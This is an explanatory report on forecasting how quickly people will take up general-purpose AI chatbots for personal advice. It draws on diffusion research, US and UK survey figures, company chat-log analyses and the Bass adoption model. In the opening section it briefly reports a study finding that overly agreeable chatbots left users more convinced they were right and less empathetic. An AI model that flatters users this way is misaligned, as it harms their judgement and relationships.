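# Forecasting how fast people will adopt AI as a life advisor

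## What does it mean to adopt an AI life advisor?

An AI life advisor is a general-purpose AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that someone asks what to do in their own life, for example whether to see a doctor about a cough, leave a job, or lend money to a brother. The term describes one use of a product that people already have and use for other tasks, such as drafting letters. Forecasting adoption means estimating how many people will ask a chatbot such questions, how often, and by what date. Sociologists and economists have been studying how new practices spread since at least the 1940s. Their methods are the natural place to start, although they developed many of them by studying seed and farm machinery, which neighbours could see each other using.

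The faster people adopt AI life advisors, the less time researchers, regulators and developers have to study the effects of the advice before most people receive it. Trials so far have been short. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) checked on UK participants two to three weeks after a single conversation, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people for five days. Some plausible harms develop more slowly. Stanford University (2026) reported that overly agreeable chatbots left users more convinced they were right and less empathetic, and any damage this does to a marriage might take years to appear.

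### From a cover letter to a job offer

A hypothetical but ordinary user, a warehouse supervisor in Leeds, opens a chatbot in January to fix the tone of a cover letter. By March she uses it most weeks, for things like recipes, a complaint to the council and her son's algebra. In June she is offered the job. It has a better salary, but also a longer commute and a manager she didn't warm to, so she describes all this to the chatbot and asks whether she should accept. By the following winter she consults it before most decisions that matter to her, and she usually does what it suggests.

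She could have become an adopter in January, March, June or the winter, depending on what the word means. Four stages are worth keeping apart:

1. **Trying an assistant.** She has used an AI chatbot at least once, for any purpose.
2. **Using it weekly.** The chatbot has a regular place in her routine, still for any purpose.
3. **Asking for personal advice.** She seeks guidance on a decision or problem of her own. This is advice use.
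4. **Relying on the advice.** She regularly seeks it and acts on it.

People don't have to go through these stages in order. Someone may ask about a rash the first time they open the app, and someone else may ask for advice three times a year without ever becoming a weekly user. Everyone at a later stage has tried an assistant, but they may have skipped the other stages.

Reliance is the hardest of the four to observe. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of the people who had discussed their health, career or relationships with the chatbot later reported following its advice. But the researchers had arranged that single conversation, and the figure does not measure whether people would come back unprompted with their next problem. In a comparison group who had only chatted about hobbies and interests, 59.5% also reported following advice, so a "yes" to that survey question can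 mean something as minor as trying a new recipe.

### Where the boundary runs

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) defines advice use in nearly the same way as the definition above. The company, which develops the assistant Claude, counted conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, typically in the form "Should I…?" or "What do I do about…?". It excluded requests for objective information and for general opinions. Health and wellness, careers, relationships and personal finance together made up 76% of the conversations it counted.

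By that rule, the supervisor in Leeds is searching for facts when she asks what warehouse managers earn in Yorkshire, and seeking advice when she asks whether the extra money is worth the commute. One conversation can include both questions. Anthropic used an automated classifier to sort the conversations and acknowledged that it may misclassify some.

Two similar kinds of product fall outside the definition. Companion apps such as Replika offer a persona to talk to, and people may use them for company without having a decision to make. Therapy and well-being apps are built for a particular purpose. For example, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, checks in on college students and steers them towards short exercises based on well-being research. Adoption of these apps is easier to forecast because a person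 has to hear of the app, download it and perhaps pay, and each step can be dated and counted. But only a survey or an analysis of chat logs can detect when a ChatGPT user first asks about a job offer.

Surveys often mix these uses. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked more than 2,000 adults about using AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to Techworld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* (2025). The answers covered both chatbots and voice assistants such as Alexa. Someone who wants comfort may not want advice, so such figures are only a rough guide to how many people use AI for advice.

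### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

The founding study of how innovations spread was about Iowa farmers adopting hybrid corn seed, which breeders produce by crossing different parent lines. Hybrid corn yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. But the first products sold for $10 or $12 a bushel when ordinary seed cost 50 cents or nothing, according to DTN's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026), a history of the seed company Pioneer. Hybrids covered less than 1% of Iowa's corn acres in 1932, 6% in 1935 and about 99% by 1942.

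In the early 1940s, Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, sent his research assistant Neal Gross to ask farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction how they had come to switch to hybrid corn, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that the seed went from experiment to almost universal use in little more than ten years, though some farmers planted it a decade before others. Farmers named their neighbours as the most influential source of information. The adoption dates came from memory, a weakness of many studies in this tradition.

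Everett Rogers turned this and hundreds of later studies into a general theory. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) defines diffusion as the process by which an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. The running total of adopters, plotted against time, usually forms an S-curve. A few people adopt at first, then more in each period, and then the curve levels off because fewer people are left to adopt. Penetration is the share of a population that has adopted by a given date. The ceiling, which modellers write as *m* or *K*, is the number or share who will ever adopt.

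Rogers also supplied the terms innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. Adoption dates often form a bell curve, and Rogers divided it at the mean and at whole standard deviations from the mean, as *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) explains. Innovators are the roughly 2.5% who adopt more than two standard deviations before the mean. Early adopters are the next 13.5%, the two majorities are 34% each, and laggards are the last 16%.

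These percentages are much less useful for forecasting than their popularity suggests. Nobody can calculate the mean adoption date until adoption is nearly over, so a claim that AI advice "has reached the early majority" already assumes how many people will eventually adopt it. The percentages are also shares of eventual adopters, not of all adults. If only 40% of adults ever ask a chatbot for personal advice, the innovators are 1% of adults. The term "laggard" also implies that the person ought to have adopted sooner, a judgement that Rogers came to acknowledge as a pro-innovation bias. Someone who keeps taking her problems to her sister is a laggard in this scheme, yet Luettgau and colleagues found that people who got advice from the chatbot had no lasting gain in well-being over people who chatted about hobbies.

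The economist Zvi Griliches brought the S-curve closer to being a forecasting tool. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) summarised the spread of hybrid corn in each region with three numbers: when it began, how steeply it rose, and where it levelled off. With a slope of 1.0 on his scale, hybrids took four years to go from 12% to 88% of the corn acreage, and with a slope of 0.5 they took eight. Profit explained much of the variation between regions. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and corn fields large, because the same percentage gain was worth more there.

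The ceilings differed widely. By 1959 hybrids had close to 100% of the acreage in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas they had levelled off at roughly 30 to 60%, because the seed did not repay its price on poor, dry land. Griliches added that a ceiling can move, for instance when breeders produce a better hybrid. This caution is relevant to AI assistants, because developers replace them every few months. A few early observations also cannot show where the ceiling is, because the first stretch of the curve looks much the same whether a region at 6% is heading for 99% or 40%.

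An S-shaped adoption curve also doesn't identify what caused it. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* disputes the standard story that hybrid corn spread from neighbour to neighbour because it was plainly better. It argues that hybrids had no unambiguous economic advantage in 1936, that a US Department of Agriculture promotional campaign better explains the early adopters, and that the droughts of 1934 and 1936 brought in the later ones. Persuasion by neighbours, a government campaign and bad weather can all produce an S-curve. The cause matters a lot for a forecast because neighbours keep talking after a campaign or drought has ended.

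The famous adoption curves are also a biased sample, because they describe innovations that succeeded. Rogers opened his book with one that failed. Over two years, a health worker in a Peruvian village of 200 families urged households to boil their drinking water, and she persuaded eleven. By local custom, boiled water was for the sick. Personal advice from a machine could meet a similar barrier in some communities, and adoption there would level off almost as soon as it began.

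### Why each stage has its own curve

Griliches charted the share of Iowa farmers who had tried hybrid seed, the share of acreage planted with it, and the share of farmers who planted nothing else. Almost no farmer planted only hybrids the first time. Most began with a small part of their acreage, and first-timers started planting larger shares only very late in the process. While adoption was under way, an observer could have correctly reported quite different adoption rates for the same farmers in the same season, depending on the measure.

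The four stages of AI adoption should separate in the same way, because different things hold people back at each. Trying an assistant takes little more than a phone and some curiosity. Weekly use requires recurring tasks. To ask for advice, a person must be willing to describe a private problem to a company's software and see that software as something to consult. Reliance probably depends on how earlier advice turned out. Each stage can therefore start at a different time, grow at a different rate and level off at a different ceiling. The share of people who have tried an assistant could be close to its limit while use for advice is still accelerating among people who have had the app for years.

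The conversion rate, the share of assistant users who also ask the assistant for personal advice, links the curves for assistant use and advice use. If 60% of adults use an assistant and 40% of those users ask it for advice, advice use is 24% of adults. If the conversion rate then rises to 70% while assistant use stays at 60%, advice use reaches 42%.

A forecast has to name its population, behaviour, frequency and date. Enock and Margetts found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of regular users had turned to AI for personal and emotional support, while Anthropic classed about 6% of the Claude conversations it sampled as requests for personal guidance. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of people and covers any use they remember, while the second is a share of conversations, with one conversation per user. One forecast that someone could check later is that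 by December 2030, 40% (a placeholder) of adults in the United Kingdom will ask a general-purpose assistant what to do about a personal decision at least once a month. If the frequency were "ever" instead of "at least once a month", the percentage would be much larger for the same behaviour.

### Adopters and current users

An S-curve of cumulative adopters can never fall, because people who stop using something still count as having adopted it. Rogers called stopping "discontinuance" and gave disappointment and replacement by something better as two common reasons for it. The problem was easy to overlook with hybrid corn because nearly all farmers in Iowa kept buying it. The seed lost its vigour after one generation, so farmers had to buy new seed every year, and the annual acreage figures recorded current use.

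With a chatbot, the gap between the two counts can grow large. The table tracks a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 600 of whom eventually ask an assistant for personal advice. For simplicity, we assume that nobody who stops asking starts again.

| Year | New adopters | Cumulative adopters | Stopped during the year | Current users at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
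| 3 | 150 | 230 | 20 | 205 |
| 4 | 190 | 420 | 55 | 340 |
| 5 | 120 | 540 | 90 | 370 |
| 6 | 45 | 585 | 85 | 330 |
| 7 | 15 | 600 | 60 | 285 |

New adopters peak in year 4. Current users peak at 370 in year 5 and then decline, while the cumulative total keeps rising to its ceiling of 600. In year 5 both totals are still going up, and the only signs of the coming decline are that new adopters have dropped from 190 to 120 and more people are leaving. At the end of year 7, a survey would show 60% penetration if the question were "Have you ever asked an AI chatbot for personal advice?" but 28.5%, and falling, if the question were about current habits.

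The figure usually reported for ChatGPT, weekly active users, counts current users and so belongs in the last column, though it covers every purpose and not only advice. The standard diffusion equations, including the Bass model, describe the growth of cumulative adopters, which are in a separate column. Anyone who fits one of those equations to weekly active users is assuming, often implicitly, that almost no one stops using ChatGPT.

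## How many people already ask AI for personal advice?

By mid-2026, probably between 20% and 35% of American adults had asked a chatbot at least once for guidance on a personal decision or problem. The range is wide because neither of the year's two most useful American surveys measured exactly this, and the companies that hold the chat logs mostly count messages or conversations, not people. Published figures for something resembling advice use range from 1.9% to 60%. Most of them are compatible after accounting for differences in the behaviour covered, the period, and the total each percentage is based on.

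### Two American surveys

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. It asked whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily. Pew then asked chatbot users whether they ever used them for a list of purposes. As shares of all adults, 20% used them "to get medical advice", 20% for diet and fitness information, 10% "for emotional support or advice" and 4% for companionship. The margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 percentage points. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the question wording.

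Pew published each purpose separately, so we don't know how many people sought both medical advice and emotional support or advice. The two groups combined could be anywhere from 20% of adults, if everyone in the smaller emotional support group also sought medical advice, to 30%, if nobody did both. The list also had no item for jobs, money or family disputes, so someone who had asked ChatGPT whether to resign could truthfully say no to every question about advice. However, some people who reported getting medical advice may only have looked up a drug's side effects.

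The tense of the question also affects the comparison. In August 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had. That figure includes people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, while the later figure of 49% comes from asking "do you ever use", which comes closer to counting current users. Like-for-like growth was therefore probably somewhat larger than the rise from 33% to 49%.

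Elon University, in North Carolina, ran the other survey with the polling firm YouGov from 18 to 22 May 2026. YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users and narrowed them to a sample of 4,031 that resembled the adult population. It gave the full questionnaire to the 1,000 who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts this group at 27% of online adults and calls them "AI companion users". The label is broad, because the most common of the seven purposes, at 66%, was amusing oneself, and someone who had used AI only for that would qualify.

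In the group, 38% had sought "advice on personal matters, like relationships, friendships, life choices", the item closest to advice use. The group made up 27% of online adults, so about 10% of online adults had sought such advice. Seeking it was enough to qualify for the group, so the screening should not have excluded anyone who had done so.

The same survey's figures for particular topics are minimum estimates. It asked about topics only if people had used AI for at least one of seven qualifying purposes, so it missed, for example, anyone who had asked AI about their blood pressure but had used it for none of those purposes. In the question-by-question results (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 67% of the group who were asked had at some time used AI to explore health or lifestyle (18% of all online adults), 41% finances (11%), 39% career or education (11%), and 31% family matters (8%). Only 12%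 of the group picked none of the topics, which also included legal matters, voting, and religious or philosophical beliefs. The other 88% amount to about 24% of online adults. Since nearly all American adults are online, the share of all adults would be only slightly lower.

The answer depends heavily on the question, even among the same 1,000 people. 38% ticked advice on personal matters, 53% agreed that they consult AI when they have a difficult situation with someone else, and 59% rated it very or moderately helpful for making personal decisions. Scaled to online adults, these figures become 10%, 14% and 16%. Some of the difference comes from the six-month limit on the first question, and some probably comes from people's tendency to agree with survey statements. A five-point rise between two surveys with different wording is therefore not evidence of growth.

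OpenAI's January 2026 policy report, *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, gives a much higher figure that is hard to use. It cites the company's own survey, in which three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months. A month later, Pew found that fewer than half of adults used chatbots at all, so the two results cannot both be right if "AI tools" means chatbots. OpenAI's respondents may have been thinking of other products, such as the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of adults told Pew they read.

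### What the chat logs count

Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, but companies sort them into categories chosen for their own purposes. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. "Practical guidance" was one of the three most common topics, with around 29% of messages according to United Nations University's summary of the study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

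That 29% is far too broad a measure of how often people ask for personal advice. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* explains that the category includes how-to advice, help with schoolwork and workout tips. Tutoring alone was about 10% of all messages, which leaves at most 19% for every other kind of practical guidance. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%, but that category is too narrow because it leaves out most questions about health, work and money. Some of those questions fall in neither category. United Nations University gives "What should I look for when choosing a health plan?" as an example of seeking information.

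OpenAI now updates these statistics in a public series called Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) covers messages up to September 2026, and *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reported in August that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses. Multimedia was growing fastest and had reached 7.8% of messages. But the charts OpenAI (2026) presented when it launched the series divide conversations into seven broad topics, none of which is personal advice. A separate label, "asking", combines advice about someone's personal life with factual questions for work and school. Advice use could therefore double without being visible in either chart. OpenAI also excludes users who have opted out of having their chats used for training, some of whom may have done so because their questions are sensitive.

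Anthropic comes closest to measuring how often people ask AI for personal advice. It sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000, and classed 37,657 of these (5.9%) as requests for personal guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. A survey item about "emotional support" or "relationships, friendships, life choices" would miss many of the health and career requests, which is one reason to treat the 10% figures from Pew and Elon as low.

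Claude's users are also not a representative sample of the population, as Anthropic warns. In a Pew survey, 6% of American adults said they use Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

### From conversations to people

Anthropic's 6% is a share of conversations, not of users. If someone uses the chatbot every day but asks for advice once a month, most of their logged conversations will be about other things.

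Suppose that every conversation has the same chance *s* of being a request for guidance, independently of all the others. The chance that someone has asked at least once in *n* conversations is then

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If *s* is 6%, then 27% of people with five conversations would have asked for personal advice at least once (1 − 0.94^5), compared with 71% of people with 20 conversations and 98% of people with 60.

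Some people seek guidance from AI much more often than others, which lowers the estimated share of people who have ever done so. Suppose a fifth of users seek guidance in 26% of their conversations and the rest in just 1%. The average is still 6%, but after 20 conversations almost everyone in the first group has asked, compared with only 18% of the second. Together that is 35% of users, instead of the 71% expected if everyone asked at the same 6% rate. The total is lower because repeat requests from the first group raise the share of conversations that involve guidance without adding new people.

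Health questions on ChatGPT come from fewer users each week than their share of messages would suggest. According to OpenAI, more than 5% of messages are about healthcare, and one in four weekly users sends at least one such message each week. In mid-2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 25 messages per user per week. If each message had an independent 5% chance of being about health, 72% of users would send one in a given week, rather than 25%. The gap arises partly because messages come in bunches (a single worry about a rash can easily take ten) and partly because some people ask about their health far more than others. Healthcare messages include insurance paperwork as well as advice. The figures also don't cover exactly the same dates, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

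So the independent calculation is best treated as an upper limit. Anthropic's data also give a lower limit: at least 6% of the users in its sample asked for guidance during those two months, because each of the 37,657 conversations came from a different person. To narrow the gap, Anthropic could publish the share of users who have at least one guidance conversation in a month, which would be more useful to forecasters than any of its current percentages.

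Estimates also depend on the length of the period they cover. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 kinds of task and found that, six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds as in their first four weeks. The share of users who have "ever" asked for advice can likewise keep rising after new sign-ups stop.

### Outside the United States

The best conversation data from elsewhere come from people who shared their own chat histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same title as OpenAI's study), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The participants donated 202,590 conversations, going back as far as December 2022. Personal use made up 55 to 64% of conversations in each country.

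The number of conversations varied widely between participants, with a median of 60 and a mean of 162. The middle half of participants had between 15 and 193. Under the simple 6% rule, 60% of people with 15 conversations would have sought guidance at least once, as would nearly everyone with 193. The average number of conversations per user is therefore a poor input for the formula.

A companion paper, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), found that the share of conversations about health ranged from 5.4% in Pakistan to 11.6% in Brazil. Between 46% and 64% of the health conversations concerned the user's own health. The most common type was a request for general information, but the researchers suspect that people phrase some personal worries as general questions. Someone who has been waking up drenched may just ask what causes night sweats. Anthropic's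 definition excludes requests for objective information, so its classifier could well leave that conversation out, and the 6% may therefore be too low.

The gap between counting conversations and counting people also appears in the paper's health-risk ratings. An AI judge rated about one in five health conversations as high-risk. But when the researchers scored each user by their worst health conversation, 52 to 62% of users fell into the high-risk group, depending on the country.

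None of this gives a national adoption rate. Every participant had to be an active ChatGPT user, two-thirds were men, and all did paid tasks online. In Britain, Enock and Margetts found that 31% of regular users used AI for personal and emotional support, while Pew's nearest equivalent is 20% of all American chatbot users. Regular users have had more occasions to ask, so the comparison doesn't show that the British are more willing than Americans to confide in a chatbot.

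Teenagers are missing from both American surveys and from OpenAI's statistics, which exclude users who say they are under 18. This gap matters for a forecast to 2030 because the 14-year-olds of 2026 will be adults by then. ChatGPT use already differs widely by age. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 57% of American adults under 50 use it, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

### What people don't report

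Many people probably don't think of their use of AI as seeking advice. The supervisor in Leeds opened her chatbot to fix a cover letter, and if a pollster had asked her that summer what she used it for, she might well have said "letters and recipes". Others may prefer not to tell a pollster. In the Elon survey, 39% of the companion group had told AI things they would not tell other people. Both surveys were mainly or wholly online, which helps with this reluctance, since people tend to be franker on a form than with an interviewer.

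People can also get AI advice without using a chatbot. A man who searches online about his chest pain and acts on the AI summary at the top of the page has taken AI advice, but he could truthfully tell Pew that he never uses a chatbot. This report's definition of an AI life advisor excludes such summaries, though the distinction will get harder to draw as search engines become more conversational.

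Household browsing panels, in which volunteers let a research firm record the websites they visit, don't rely on people's memory. They are good for tracking whether assistant use is rising but nearly useless for measuring advice use, because a visit to ChatGPT's website looks the same whether the visitor wants a spreadsheet formula or help with a divorce. On a shared computer, the record may not show which member of the household was typing. A panel that covers only computers also misses a lot of the activity, since 60% of Elon's companion group generally used a phone.

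### A range for advice use

| Behaviour | Period | Share of what | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using any chatbot | "Ever use", February 2026 | US adults | 49% | Pew Research Center |
| Getting medical advice from a chatbot | "Ever use", February 2026 | US adults | 20% | Pew Research Center |
| Emotional support or advice | "Ever use", February 2026 | US adults | 10% | Pew Research Center |
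| Advice on personal matters | Six months to May 2026 | US online adults | 10% | Calculated from Rainie and Husser |
| Exploring health, money, career, family, law, voting or beliefs | Ever, as of May 2026 | US online adults | At least 24% | Calculated from Rainie and Husser |
| Asking ChatGPT about healthcare | One week, reported January 2026 | ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 25% | OpenAI |
| Personal guidance | March and April 2026 | Claude conversations, one per user | 6% | Anthropic |
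| Relationships and personal reflection | Mid-2025 | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% | United Nations University |
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | Mid-2025 | ChatGPT messages | 29% | United Nations University |

The bottom of the 20 to 35% range is Pew's figure for medical advice alone. It could be slightly too high if many of those people only looked up facts, but Elon's floor of 24%, from a separate sample, makes a much lower number unlikely. The top is a judgement that leaves room for people who asked only about a job, a debt or a relative, since Pew's medical and emotional groups together cannot exceed 30% of adults. A figure above 35% would mean that more than 71% of chatbot users had sought personal guidance, which seems high when three in ten of them use a chatbot less than several times a week. A forecaster who needs a single number could reasonably use 27%.

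With assistant use at 49%, the range implies that 41% to 71% of users ask for personal advice. If personal advice includes only relationships and life choices, 10 to 16% of adults is a more defensible estimate.

The share of adults who regularly ask AI for advice must be lower than the share who have ever asked, and there is less evidence about it. About 34% of American adults use a chatbot at least several times a week. If a quarter of them ask about their health in a given week, as ChatGPT's weekly users do worldwide, that is 8 or 9% of adults. Including people who ask about work, money or relationships would raise this figure, while excluding those who ask only factual health questions would lower it, so one adult in ten per week is a fair rough estimate. The monthly share must be between that and the share who have ever asked.

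## How does the Bass model turn early users into a forecast?

The Bass model is an equation that predicts how many people will adopt something new each year after its launch. It needs three numbers: the ceiling *m*, a coefficient of innovation *p* and a coefficient of imitation *q*. A forecaster estimates them from the first few years of adoption, or borrows them from similar products, and can then calculate the whole S-curve, including when new adoptions peak. Frank Bass, a marketing professor at Purdue University, published the model in 1969. By 2022 his paper had more than 10,000 citations, according to Muller and Peres's *Innovation Diffusion* (2022), a history of the field.

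### From one assumption to an S-curve

Bass considered only the people who will eventually adopt. Among those who have not adopted yet, he assumed, the chance of adopting now is

*p* + *qF*(*t*)

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, which starts at 0 and approaches 1. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, covers every influence that doesn't depend on earlier adopters, such as an advertisement, a news story or simple curiosity. The term *qF*(*t*) covers the influence of earlier adopters, which grows with their number. Whether *q* really measures influence is a separate question. Strictly, the sum is a rate per year, not a probability, so it can exceed 1.

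Suppose that *p* is 0.03 and *q* is 0.38 per year in the hypothetical town where 600 of 1,000 adults will eventually ask an assistant for personal advice. At launch there are no earlier adopters, so people adopt at a rate of 0.03 × 600 = 18 a year. Once 100 people have adopted, the rate for each of the 500 remaining eventual adopters is 0.03 + 0.38 × 100/600, or about 0.093, so the town gains about 47 adopters a year. With 300 adopters, it gains 66 a year. With 500 adopters, each remaining person is more likely to adopt than before, but only 100 are left, so the town gains about 35 a year.

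In general, the rate of new adoption is the chance for each remaining person multiplied by the share of people remaining:

*f*(*t*) = [*p* + *qF*(*t*)][1 − *F*(*t*)]

Multiplying *f*(*t*) by the ceiling *m* gives the number of new adopters per year. Since *f* is the rate at which *F* changes, this is a differential equation. To solve it, put everything involving *F* on one side:

d*F* / [(*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)] = d*t*

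Integrating both sides from launch, when *F* = 0, gives

ln(*p* + *qF*) − ln(1 − *F*) = (*p* + *q*)*t* + ln *p*

and solving for *F* gives the curve itself:

*F*(*t*) = [1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)] / [1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)]

At launch the top of the fraction is zero, so *F* is zero. As time passes, both exponential terms shrink towards zero and *F* approaches 1. They shrink faster when *p* + *q* is larger. A larger ratio *q*/*p* keeps the curve low for longer before it climbs, because it keeps the bottom of the fraction large in the early years.

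The peak follows from multiplying out the equation for *f*, which gives *p* + (*q* − *p*)*F* − *qF*². Plotted against *F*, this is an upside-down parabola, and its highest point is at

*F* = 1/2 − *p*/(2*q*)

New adoptions therefore peak a little before half of the eventual adopters have joined. Putting that value of *F* into the logarithmic equation above gives the time of the peak:

*t* = ln(*q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

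If *p* is larger than *q*, the formula gives a negative time, which means adoption is fastest on the first day and declines after that. Blockbuster films follow this pattern, as Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model*, a technical guide for marketers.

### What the average coefficients imply

Forecasters most often quote averages of 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 for *q*. With these values, new adoptions peak about 6.2 years after launch, when 46% of eventual adopters have adopted. Raising *q* to 0.8 moves the peak to about 4.0 years, when 48% have adopted. The table shows the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by the end of each year.

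| Years since launch | *F*(*t*) with *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.38 | *F*(*t*) with *p* = 0.03, *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% |
| 3 | 15% | 29% |
| 4 | 23% | 49% |
| 5 | 33% | 69% |
| 6 | 44% | 84% |
| 7 | 55% | 92% |
| 8 | 65% | 97% |
| 10 | 81% | 99% |

The two curves are less than a percentage point apart after one year, but after five years one is more than twice as high as the other. If adoption of AI advice began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, new adoptions would peak in early 2029 with the average coefficients and in November 2026 with a *q* of 0.8.

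Multiplying these shares by the ceiling gives penetration. In the town where 60% of adults will eventually adopt, new adoptions would peak when about 28% of all adults had adopted.

Marketing researchers usually credit the averages to *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990), which pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. These covered fewer than 213 independent products, because several researchers had analysed the same data. The pool also mixed countries, kinds of innovation and estimation methods, so there is no particular reason to expect a new product to match the average.

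Other reasonable defaults give quite different dates. *The Bass Model of Diffusion* (Jeyaraj and Sabherwal, 2014) also draws on earlier studies and suggests 0.01 for *p* and 0.40 for *q* as starting values for a computer's search for the best fit. Used as a forecast, these values would put the peak at 9.0 years. The lower *p* accounts for all of the difference, since it would put the peak at 9.3 years if *q* stayed at 0.38.

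Rogers defines innovators as the first 2.5% of people to adopt, but in the Bass model they are everyone who adopts because of *p*. With the average coefficients, that is about 21% of all adopters, some of whom adopt very late.

### The colour television forecast

*A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (Bass, 1969) tested the equation on eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of the size and timing of their sales peaks. The data were historical, so this mainly tested whether the equation could describe past sales. The paper also contained a long-range forecast for colour television sets, whose sales were still booming when Bass began work on it.

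According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?* (1998), manufacturers had built capacity for fourteen million colour televisions by 1966, when Bass predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at around seven million or a little less. He received angry phone calls, some from Wall Street. Sales did peak in 1968, and some manufacturers went out of business. The profile is admiring and was first published by the university where Bass then worked, but sources from the time support much of it.

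Bass was arguing against forecasts like the one in *The Color Television Industry* (Ward, 1966), an analysis for investors. Ward estimated that sales of colour sets had grown by about 80% in a year to roughly 4.6 million, projected 6.5 to 7 million for 1967, and thought smaller and cheaper sets could raise sales further. But in autumn 1968 the trade magazine Mart (1968) expected sales of only 6 million for that year. In early 1971 another trade publication, Television Digest (1971), expected nearly 6 million for the coming year. A different issue of Television Digest reported an industry survey which found that colour picture-tube plants had run at 48% of capacity in 1970.

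Bass was right about the excess capacity and the coming end of the boom, although the peak was probably closer to six million than seven. His equation fits the years after the peak less well. In the model, new adoptions fall almost as fast as they rose, but the trade expected sales in 1971 to be about as high as in 1968. One likely reason is that sales include second sets and replacements, while the equation covers only first purchases.

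### Estimating the three numbers

Bass's original method was an ordinary regression. Write *S* for the cumulative number of adopters and *s* for the number of new adopters in a period. Multiplying out the Bass equation gives

*s* = *a* + *bS* + *cS*²

where *a* = *pm*, *b* = *q* − *p* and *c* = −*q*/*m*. A forecaster regresses new adopters on cumulative adopters and their square, and then works backwards:

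*m* = [−*b* − √(*b*² − 4*ac*)] / (2*c*), *p* = *a*/*m*, *q* = −*cm*

The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* fits the model by regression to 35 quarters of iPhone sales, from 2007 to early 2016. The regression gives a ceiling of 2,084 million phones, with *p* = 0.0018 and *q* = 0.115 per quarter. The usual averages are annual, so these rates must be multiplied by four before comparing them, which gives about 0.007 and 0.46. Fitted sales peak 35.8 quarters after launch, almost exactly when the data end.

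The ceiling in this example is much less certain than its four digits suggest. It depends heavily on *c*, which measures how strongly growth is bending downwards, and the standard error of *c* is 38% of its estimated size even after nearly nine years of data. The ceiling also counts phones rather than people, so someone on her fourth iPhone is counted four times.

A close fit is weak evidence that the model is appropriate. The same chapter fits the equation to worldwide semiconductor sales, which involve constant repeat buying and are not an adoption process in any ordinary sense. The regression explains 95% of the variation, but taken literally, it implies that annual chip sales would peak in 2021 and fall to less than 1% of that peak by 2088.

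Most researchers now prefer nonlinear least squares. A computer tries many combinations of *m*, *p* and *q*, calculates the new adopters each combination implies for every period, *m*[*F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − 1)], and keeps the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors. This method uses the exact growth over each period, whereas ordinary regression treats a whole quarter or year as a single instant. Maximum likelihood instead picks the values that make the observed adoption dates most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* reports that maximum likelihood outperformed ordinary regression on eight products. Jeyaraj and Sabherwal still recommend nonlinear least squares, because its error estimates allow for more than sampling error and it has generally done best in comparisons.

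Their own application shows how the software's settings can affect the estimates. They fitted the model to 452 American organisations that adopted electronic commerce between 1989 and 2003, and required *p* and *q* to add up to less than 1. The estimate for *q* was 0.9999, so the limit largely determined it, and the best fit without the limit might have been higher. The fit was still reasonable. It put the peak at 9.2 years, compared with 10 in the data, but predicted only 113 adopters in the peak year instead of 136. A forecaster working on AI should set the limit well above 1, or remove it, since adoption could plausibly be faster than anything in the older studies.

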